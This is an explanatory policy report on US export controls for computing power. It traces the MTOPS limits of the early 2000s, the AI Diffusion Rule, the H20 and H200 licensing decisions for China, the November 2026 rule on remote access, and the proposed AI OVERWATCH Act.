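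The justification for the 190,000 MTOPS limit was the weakest. In December 2001 the President's report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early in 2002, and it named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was producing one as of May 2002. The increase had begun with a letter from an industry coalition co-chaired by Unisys's director of government affairs. Few sales were at stake, since Commerce had received only 16 license applications in 2001 for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15.

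Commerce replied that its review had been thorough and that the market had only developed more slowly than expected. It also quoted GAO's own finding that clusters made the controls ineffective. GAO answered that clusters were still slower and less convenient than a single large machine, and that the higher limit let buyers avoid those drawbacks by buying one. The State Department admitted that the President's analysis had gaps, but still thought that fast computers were no longer controllable.

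GAO and State also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the Pentagon's own computing needs. GAO concluded that the government was lifting controls on machines with serious military uses and should have studied the consequences, while State doubted that controlling the few remaining machines was worthwhile.

GAO was right that the departments had not done the work the law required, and that their market forecast was wrong. But a better study might not have led to a lower limit. The White House had reported in 1999 that its security agencies could find no speed at which computers suddenly became useful for military work. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, less than half the speed of a Power Mac G4. A limit low enough to cover every computer capable of such work would also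 have covered ordinary desktops.

### A new measure in 2006

By 2000 government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was outdated. It depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and largely ignored how quickly data moved between the processor and memory. But the 1998 act had written MTOPS into law. In December 2001 the United States refused to support a European proposal to drop the MTOPS limit from the Wassenaar list, partly because its own law required it. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the computer provisions.

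The Wassenaar members agreed on a replacement, adjusted peak performance, in December 2005. It measures how many trillion additions and multiplications a computer can perform each second on high-precision numbers, and gives extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. President Bush reported the change to Congress in February 2006, according to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers*. That April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) added the measure to the regulations and set a new threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops.

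The new formula was better at separating specially ordered supercomputers from common commercial systems, but it still measured speed, so newer computers would exceed any limit based on it. Commerce had taken a different approach to chips in January 2003, when it stopped requiring licenses to export general-purpose processors of any speed to most countries. It kept the requirement for military users in countries such as China and Russia.

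### The work of keeping a limit current

James Lewis, the Commerce official listed as the contact for the August 1999 rule, later wrote for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that the MTOPS limits had needed constant updating. In 1999 the White House promised to review them every six months. To do that well, Commerce needed its own forecasts of the computer market and a Pentagon study of what foreign militaries could do with each faster generation of machines. Senior Commerce officials told GAO that they lacked the resources to assess foreign availability. The Defense agency that wrote about military uses relied on the 1998 study because it could not afford a new one.

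Old limits also created work long after they had stopped being useful. In January 2002 Commerce had about 700 overdue checks on American computers in China, some on machines no longer fast enough to be controlled. Chinese officials decided when inspectors could visit, so Commerce could not clear the backlog just by hiring more people.

If the agency is slow to raise the limit, the control becomes stricter without anyone deciding it should, because more ordinary computers exceed it. The 2006 reform did not solve this problem. The Wassenaar members agreed to another increase in December 2009, but the President did not send Congress the report required by the 1998 act until February 2011, according to the official notice quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

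## AI chip and model controls that have already been reversed

With the AI chip controls of October 2022, the government again tried to limit how much computing power Americans could sell abroad. It has loosened those controls three times since May 2025. It stopped enforcing a worldwide licensing rule, let Nvidia resume selling a recently banned chip to China, and agreed to consider licenses for a much more powerful one. None of these steps needed a vote in Congress. In November 2026 the government formally repealed the worldwide rule, but the same document restricted data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

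### How the rules measure a chip

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licenses to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection-speed test. It also required licenses for sales to companies headquartered in China, or in any other country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips were going somewhere else.

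The 2023 rule measures chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × length of each number in bits

The formula doubles the count because each operation combines a multiplication and an addition. It also multiplies by the numbers' length in bits because a chip can usually handle twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones, so the product is about the same for both.

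Nvidia's H200, a data center chip, can perform about 495 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The main threshold in the 2023 rule is 4,800, with lower limits for chips that have high performance for their area. Like the MTOPS measure for computers, TPP measures a theoretical maximum and doesn't include memory speed.

| | TPP | Equivalent in H200s |
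|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, designed for China | 2,370 | 0.15 |
| Main threshold for one chip, October 2023 | 4,800 | 0.3 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 1 |
| Ceiling for easier review of sales to China, January 2026 | 21,000 | 1.3 |
| Threshold for data centers serving Chinese companies, November 2026 | 12,000,000 | 760 |
| AI Diffusion Rule's cap for most countries, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |

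### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule required a license to export the most powerful chips to any country, with exceptions for favored buyers. Companies from 18 close allies could buy almost freely, while China and other embargoed countries remained shut out. Most other countries each had a national cap equivalent to about 50,000 H200s over three years. A buyer there could still get about 1,700 H200s a year without counting toward the cap, and cloud companies that met security standards could apply to build more.

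The rule also created entry 4E091, the first US export control written specifically for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, roughly what 33,000 H200s could perform in 90 days at 40 percent of their top speed. Developers could still publish the weights of any model. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives May 15 as the compliance date for most of the rule.

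Nvidia and Oracle publicly criticized the rule in January, and the European Commission objected that it treated some EU members worse than others. On May 13, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS promised to formally repeal the rule and later replace it. Also on May 13, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export controls.

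The case against the rule relied on predictions, because nobody had yet had to comply with it. Satellite makers had spent more than a decade collecting examples of lost sales before Congress acted, while the chip industry got its rule dropped in four months, partly because the new administration could act by itself and had no stake in defending its predecessor's work. The objection from allies was easier to check, since the rule plainly ranked them. The rule was dropped so quickly that nobody found out whether the caps would have reduced smuggling or pushed customers toward Chinese suppliers.

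### Eighteen months of a rule nobody enforced

BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 19, 2026. It had planned from the start to rescind only "portions" of the rule and issue a more streamlined framework, according to its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2026). In February 2026 BIS sent the White House budget office a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", but the repeal came through a separate rulemaking.

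Meanwhile, companies had to work out which requirements still applied. The hardest case was a license requirement older than the AI Diffusion Rule. Since November 2023, selling H200s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, had required a license because the parent company was based in China. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another section of the regulations. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, an exporter could reasonably ask whether the requirement had disappeared too, since the old section no longer contained it and the new section was part of the unenforced rule.

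BIS received enough questions about this to issue guidance, according to Holland & Knight (2026). On May 31, 2026, more than a year after the announcement, BIS confirmed that the license requirement had continued to apply. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the way BIS rolled back the rule.

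When BIS loosened its policy on H200 sales in January 2026, it said it would still presume denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. An attentive lawyer might have inferred then that those sales needed a license, but exporters should not have had to infer a major restriction from a rule on another subject. On BIS's reading, a company that had guessed wrong and sold chips to a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company had broken the law.

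### What the repeal removed and what it kept

The November rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept two parts that are very important to chipmakers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Provision | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| License to send top chips to any country | Removed, though many countries still need one |
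| National caps and the exceptions built around them | Removed |
| Entry 4E091 on model weights | Removed |
| License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, for certain shipments involved in developing and making chips | Kept |
| US jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips going anywhere in the world | Kept |
| License for companies headquartered in embargoed countries, from 2023 | Still applies |

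The United States claims jurisdiction over many foreign-made chips because their makers use American technology or equipment. The AI Diffusion Rule extended this claim to chips bound for any destination. Nvidia's most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, and without the extension BIS would probably have had difficulty controlling a direct shipment from there to Malaysia. The administration repealed the worldwide license requirement but kept the extended jurisdiction, which lets it add license requirements for one country at a time.

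BIS did not replace 4E091. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists several related provisions that were also removed, including the definition of "model weights" and a rule covering weights that foreigners produced with American technology. The government evidently still has other ways to control models, because it placed two of Anthropic's under export control in 2026 while it was not enforcing 4E091.

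The repeal freed very little trade, because BIS had never enforced the provisions it deleted. Exporters had been free of them since May 2025, and the repeal mainly made the controls harder to reimpose. Gayed, an investment writer who was recommending Nvidia's shares, called it one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy, which is true of the number of provisions deleted.

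### The H20, banned in April and released in July

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay just within the 2023 limits. Its TPP was about 2,370, and chips of its kind needed a license at 2,400 or above. But its memory was faster than that of the H100, a much more powerful chip that Nvidia could not sell to China. TPP does not measure memory speed, which matters greatly for running a trained model.

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, saying the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement covered chips with the H20's memory speed or connection speed, which TPP does not measure. BIS imposed it by notifying Nvidia directly, without first publishing a rule. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it had made or ordered and could no longer sell.

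The reversal was just as informal. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang met President Trump, the company announced that the government had assured it of licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to trade talks in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales.

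Huang had argued that banning American chips would only give Huawei the Chinese market and the money to improve its own products. A group of former officials and policy researchers replied in a letter to Lutnick that the H20 was valuable for running advanced models and that China could not make enough equivalent chips. Both sides made testable claims, but the government published no assessment before either decision. When the government raised the computer limits around 2000, the law at least required it to send Congress a report, which GAO could criticize, but no such law applied to the H20.

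The rollback allowed Nvidia to export H20s to China, but few sales followed, largely because Chinese officials raised security concerns and discouraged companies from buying them. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### Conditions for selling the H200 to China

Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had kept campaigning for access to the Chinese market, and supporters of the sale again argued that it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Opponents in Congress responded with the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would let Congress block such exports.

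The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips already on sale in the United States that had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits were generous, falling just above AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, and well above the H200.

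An applicant had to meet a long list of conditions:

- China and Macau could receive no more than half as much of a given chip, measured in TPP, as American customers had received since its launch.
- The exports could not delay any American order or use factory capacity needed for American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chip's performance.
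- The chips could not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, or to companies on the Entity List.
- The buyer had to describe its physical security and how it screened its own customers, and identify those in China and seven other places who would use the chips remotely.

If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could export up to 500,000 to China. American sales counted from the chip's launch, so two years of them had raised the cap before the first export. Applicants that did not provide the certifications still faced a presumption of denial, and officials could also refuse applicants that provided them.

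BIS also made cloud companies promise that, without its permission, they would not transfer the weights of models trained on the exported chips to anyone not named in the license application. The administration used this license condition to control some model weights while declining to enforce 4E091.

The easier review covered only chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumed denial for shipments from other countries, and for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

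These terms also helped the government collect its share. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the United States simultaneously raised tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. A chip made in Taiwan had to enter the United States for testing before it could go to China, so the government could charge the 25 percent as an import tariff. Loveless' *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* calls this charge a "25% U.S. Cut". The 15 percent arrangement for the H20 was legally weaker because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control act forbids fees for license applications.

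BIS said the new policy was necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. The conditions address the worry that Chinese orders would leave American customers short of chips. They do less to address the larger objection that the chips would help China build better AI, since a civilian Chinese company could meet every condition and still train a leading model.

### What reached China

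BIS expected the rule to produce about 100 more license applications a year. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, reported the first deliveries in late August, seven months after the rule took effect.

The United States had by then approved up to 100,000 H200s for each Chinese buyer, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Unnamed sources said ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said H200 sales to Chinese customers made up less than 1 percent of the company's data center revenue. That revenue was $89 billion for the quarter, so the sales came to less than $890 million.

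Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China grew in the next quarter and then stopped. The company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle. On November 17 Kress, now interim chief executive, told analysts that the company's forecast included no more such sales. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) also reported the halt.

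At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s. The 50 percent cap would have blocked sales on that scale only if American customers had bought fewer than 160,000, and they had probably bought far more. The cap therefore does not explain why so few chips went to China.

Licensed sales to China were also a small part of Nvidia's business, making up about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue it reported for the quarter. This weakens the argument that the company needed the Chinese market to pay for its research, though Nvidia could reply that it would have sold much more without the restrictions.

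### New limits on rented chips

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Japan or Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and let a Chinese customer train models on them.

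The rule that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 also restricted this business. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The rule applies wherever the data center is located, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described it as covering data centers in embargoed countries.

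BIS controls the chips based on what the data center will do with them, rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. If a data center buys chips for a German customer and later rents them to a Chinese one, its owner needs a license for the change. Officials will review applications case by case. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

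The control also has no de minimis allowance, so it works much like the see-through rule that satellite makers complained about. That probably matters less here, because AI chips make up so much of a server's value that few servers would have qualified for the allowance.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are contestable. An operator that bought its chips lawfully could argue that continuing to rent them out is neither an export nor a transfer. But the threat would work even if the operator were right, because a data center that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon lose customers.

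### How much computing 12,000,000 TPP is

An H200 has a TPP of 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, to reach the threshold. ByteDance's reported delivery of 10,000 H200s would be 13 times the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough.

BIS says it wants to keep Chinese companies from training and running advanced models on American chips. The threshold is low for training. At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H200s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that 4E091 used to define a controlled model. Finishing in 90 days would take about 43 times as many chips.

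The threshold makes more sense as a limit on running models, or on smaller experiments. It also makes evasion harder, because a company would have to divide a large training run among dozens of data centers to keep each below the limit. To prevent this, BIS counts "linked data centers", which share work over a network, as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS would count them as one. It expects the threshold to be a major subject of public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

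A fixed TPP threshold will also become stricter as chips improve, just as the MTOPS limits did. If future chips have ten times the H200's performance, 76 of them will require a license.

### Five more countries

The November rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

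The table shows what changed in practice for sales and rentals of H200s.

| Transaction | Before November 19, 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company buys chips for a data center in China | License, case-by-case since January | Same |
| Its subsidiary buys chips for a data center in Malaysia | License, presumption of denial | Same |
| It rents 5,000 chips from a Japanese data center | No license | License, case-by-case |
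| It rents 500 chips from a Japanese data center with no other such customers | No license | No license |
| A Malaysian company buys chips for its own use | No license | License |
| An American company sends chips to its own data center in Malaysia, for its own use | No license | No license if the exporter reports |

The AI Diffusion Rule would also have limited sales to all five countries, but it treated them like most of the world. The new rule singles them out and favors American cloud companies over local ones, which makes it easier for Washington to defend at home. But Malaysia and Singapore have much the same reason to object as the countries that complained about second-tier status in 2025.

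### Who wanted the November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies normally present their rules as their own, so the wording suggests that BIS wanted to distance itself from this one. The title uses the administration's new official term for artificial intelligence.

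The timing suggests that the rule was a response to a scandal at Nvidia. Huang had resigned days earlier, after reports about his relationship with an associate at Megaspeed, a Chinese company. Johnson writes that Megaspeed had reportedly arranged $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

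But officials had probably been working on the rule for longer. Wiley called it "long-awaited", and Morrison Foerster wrote that observers had generally expected parts of it. The scandal may have determined the rule's timing more than its content. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule. He said that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

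The evidence for the rule was stronger on chip rentals than on diversion. Chinese companies could legally rent American chips abroad, so the existing controls left a gap even without smuggling. Diversion through the five countries is harder to measure because it depends on hidden resales, and the accusations about Megaspeed were still under scrutiny when BIS issued the rule. BIS used its authority under the 2018 act to put the rule into effect before taking public comments, so companies and foreign governments could challenge its account of the risks only after the controls had begun.

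## The attempt to write AI chip controls into law

The Commerce Department made the AI chip controls by regulation or by letter, so it has been able to loosen them without a vote in Congress. Since December 2025, Republicans and Democrats have been trying to limit that power with the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill would require Commerce to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and bar it from licensing the most powerful ones, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put a version of the bill into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027, with a ban of at least 18 months.

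### Which chips and which buyers

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) ten days after President Trump announced the H200 sales. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a stricter version, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), the following April. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other senators from both parties joined him.

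Both bills apply to "covered" chips, which are data center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. The threshold is lower for chips with high performance relative to their area. A chip also counts if its memory bandwidth is at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, so the bills cover the H20 despite its low TPP. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that Mast's bill would apply to any processor at least as capable as the H20.

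The Senate bill adds a category of "restricted" chips, which Commerce could not license for China. For older chips, this category starts at 21,000 TPP, the ceiling in the H200 rule. For chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, it starts at 4,800, so Nvidia could not get around the ban by designing a new chip slightly weaker than the H200.

| Chip | Category in the Senate bill | Could Commerce license it for a Chinese buyer? |
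|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (2,370 TPP, fast memory) | Covered | Yes, after notice to Congress |
| Nvidia H200 (15,800 TPP) | Covered | Yes, after notice to Congress |
| Nvidia B200, from the Blackwell generation (36,000 TPP) | Restricted | No |
| Invented data center chip launched in 2027 (10,000 TPP) | Restricted | No |
| Graphics card made and sold for home gaming | Outside the bill | Depends on existing Commerce rules |

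The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Mast's original bill also named Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, and later versions let the Secretary of State add other countries that are under a US arms embargo. The restrictions apply to buyers headquartered in these countries as well as buyers located there, so they cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Each sale would need its own license from Commerce.

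Both bills would also cancel existing licenses for these buyers and make Commerce refuse new ones until 14 days after it sent Congress a strategy on AI competition with China. Neither bill sets a deadline for the strategy, so Commerce would largely control how long the freeze lasted.

One part of the bill would loosen controls by letting an American company that Commerce designated as "trusted" send covered chips to its own data centers in most countries without the usual licenses. Under the Senate bill, the company would have to keep at least half of its covered computing power in the United States, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10 percent, and screen its customers. Banks did not list this exemption among the main provisions of the defense bill version in July, so it may have been dropped.

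### Thirty days for Congress

Mast modeled the bill on the review of foreign arms sales that Congress has carried out since 1976, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025). Suppose Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company. Under the bill, before approving the license, Commerce and the other departments would have to send the application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, naming the buyer and the quantity. Commerce could not issue the license for 30 days, and Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution prohibiting the sale.

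The arms sale rules require notice only above certain dollar amounts, but the AI bill has no minimum, so Commerce would have to notify Congress about even a single server.

Congress would rarely be able to block a sale the President wanted. A joint resolution needs his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, and Mast's bill counts only resolutions enacted within the 30 days. The Constitution gives the President ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto. That leaves less than three weeks for the votes in both chambers and the override. Blocking arms sales has been difficult even without such a tight deadline. In 2019 both chambers voted to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

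The certifications would probably constrain officials more than the threat of a resolution would. The Senate bill would require Commerce to certify that the government had no information indicating that the buyer supported China's military, even indirectly, and that the sale would not reduce the American lead in installed computing power. Commerce would also have to send Congress the analysis behind both statements. These certifications could be hard to defend. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) calls Alibaba and Tencent "Chinese military companies". Tencent had reportedly received about 10,000 H200s by late summer. An official could still sign, but would have to explain the decision to committees that disagreed.

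### From a House committee to the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's bill 42–2 on January 21, 2026, with one member voting present (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026). Democrats supported the bill after the committee added a two-year ban on Blackwell sales to China (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House*, 2026). The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, had proposed a bill to ban the H200 as well, but the committee had not taken it up, ArcaMax reported.

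The versions since then have differed on how long the ban should last and how Congress could stop other sales.

| Version | Ban on the most powerful chips | How Congress could stop other sales |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | None | Joint resolution, with fast-track rules in both chambers |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | No end date | 30-day wait, but no special procedure |
| Mast's text for the House defense bill, June 2026 | No end date | Joint resolution, without fast-track rules |
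| Version for the final defense act, as reported in December 2026 | At least 18 months | 30-day window to block licenses |

Mast offered the June text as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). In July Banks got his bill into the leadership's package of amendments to the Senate defense bill. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes an 18-month ban and lists new certifications, including one that a sale would not give unauthorized parties remote access to the chips.

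The same package included two other bills. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, to catch smuggling. The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking machines to China, and would require American permission to service restricted machines there. The main foreign suppliers affected would be ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

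The defense act is a useful place to put chip controls because Congress passes one every year, but a provision in one chamber's version may not become law. In October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass a defense bill containing an earlier Banks proposal, the GAIN AI Act, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies serve American customers before foreign ones, but it was left out of the final defense act. Banks says Commerce later put its main principles into the H200 rule, but Commerce can withdraw a rule without asking Congress.

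The 2027 defense bill also had problems unrelated to chips. The House passed its version by only 216 to 214 (Office of Rep. Kat Cammack, *Congresswoman Kat Cammack Secures Ten Amendments in House-Passed National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). In July, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost.

On December 3, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4, the leaders had not released the final text, though they might do so within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and send it to Trump.

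### The White House and the chip makers

In January, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued against the bill, and some of Trump's supporters said it would weaken his authority. But Mast said administration officials had helped with its wording. By mid-July the administration had still not stated its views publicly, according to a news report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks reposted as *Tech* (2026).

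Banks presents the bill as writing Trump's own policy into law. That is mostly accurate, since Commerce was not approving Blackwell sales to China, but the law would stop Trump from changing the policy himself. He could veto the defense act, but when he vetoed one in December 2020, Congress overrode him.

Nvidia has changed its position more visibly. Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* reports that Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the GAIN AI Act, while Microsoft, a large chip buyer, supported it. Faisal writes that Nvidia lobbied with White House backing to remove the measure from the defense act. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million fighting his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" The bill would cost Nvidia little now, since the company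 has stopped selling H200s to China and has told investors to expect no revenue there. It would cost more if Chinese officials became willing to let companies buy Blackwells.

The scandal over Nvidia's foreign customers strengthened the argument for the companion bill on tracking, because Huang acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he maintained that the company had followed the rules (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026, in Newsweek). Scott also complained about Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Commerce had restricted such rentals by regulation in November, and the defense act version also has a provision on them.

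### The bill beside the satellite law of 1998

Section 1513 of the 1998 defense act put satellites on the Munitions List and left officials no way to take them off. The Senate's AI bill is stricter in that it bans some sales outright, but it gives officials more room to adjust the control.

| | Satellite law, section 1513 | AI OVERWATCH Act, Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| What Congress fixed | Satellites stay on the Munitions List | Licenses for covered chips, refusal for restricted ones |
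| Foreign buyers affected | All | Those based in countries of concern, or owned by companies based there |
| Who may change what it covers | Only Congress | Commerce, after at least two years and with other departments' support |
| Expiry | None | None, but the defense act version of the ban lasts at least 18 months |
| Waiver | None from the list itself, though the President could waive a separate ban on launches in China | None |
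| Evidence that would end the control | None specified | None for the ban as a whole, though Commerce could change limits if this did not harm national security |

Commerce could not change the chip limits until 24 months after it submitted the strategy. It would then have to consult the two committees 30 days before any change, update the strategy and win a majority vote of the departments on the Operating Committee. In ordinary license cases, that committee's chair decides alone. Commerce's power to change the limits also covers restricted chips, so a later administration could shrink the ban considerably without Congress's approval.

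The bill also fixes the definition of TPP as it stood on January 1, 2026. Congress did the same with MTOPS in the 1990s, which later made that outdated measure harder to replace. Commerce might be able to add a better measure under its power to change the limits, but only after the two years had passed.

The biggest difference is the 18-month limit in the defense act version. Congress had to vote to repeal the satellite restrictions, but the chip ban would expire without a vote. If it began in December 2026, it would last until at least June 2028, when Trump would still be in office. Commerce could keep refusing licenses after that, but would no longer be required to.

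Opponents of chip sales would probably try to renew the ban before then. They could try to add a renewal to the defense act that Congress normally passes in December, which in 2027 would be six months before the earliest end date. They would need a majority in both chambers, while the ban's critics would only have to stop the provision.

However, the ban would be hard to lift early without a waiver. Under the 2013 satellite law, the President can allow an export to China if he finds it in the national interest. The Senate's AI bill gives him no such power over restricted chips, even for a sale his security advisers consider harmless.

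No finding would automatically end the ban either. The strategy must examine whether access to American chips would make China reduce its own chip production, which is close to the question Huang and his critics have argued about since 2025. It must also estimate, if possible, what China could achieve with only its own chips. Whatever the strategy concluded, sales of covered chips could resume 14 days after Commerce submitted it, and the ban on restricted chips would continue. But the strategy could help Congress decide whether to renew the ban. On satellites, Congress waited more than a decade to order such an assessment, which then helped supporters win the repeal.

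### Should Congress decide?

Supporters of the bill worry that a president could trade the controls away. Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, warned in Mast's December announcement against selling off the American lead in AI computing "for short-term profit". Warren told the December 3 hearing that people in the administration stood to make money from chip sales to China. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) argue that Washington cannot say it wants to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

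There is good evidence for the general worry. The administration linked the release of the H20 to trade talks and took a share of the revenue from licensed sales. But trading a control for something valuable is not always a mistake, and a statutory ban would also prevent deals that benefited the United States. The certifications address this problem better than the ban because they let a president approve a sale but require officials to explain why it is safe.

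The case against legislating is partly economic. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress should leave the chip provisions out of the defense act to avoid harming the AI chip industry. Others argue that selling China chips that are not the most advanced keeps it dependent on American technology.

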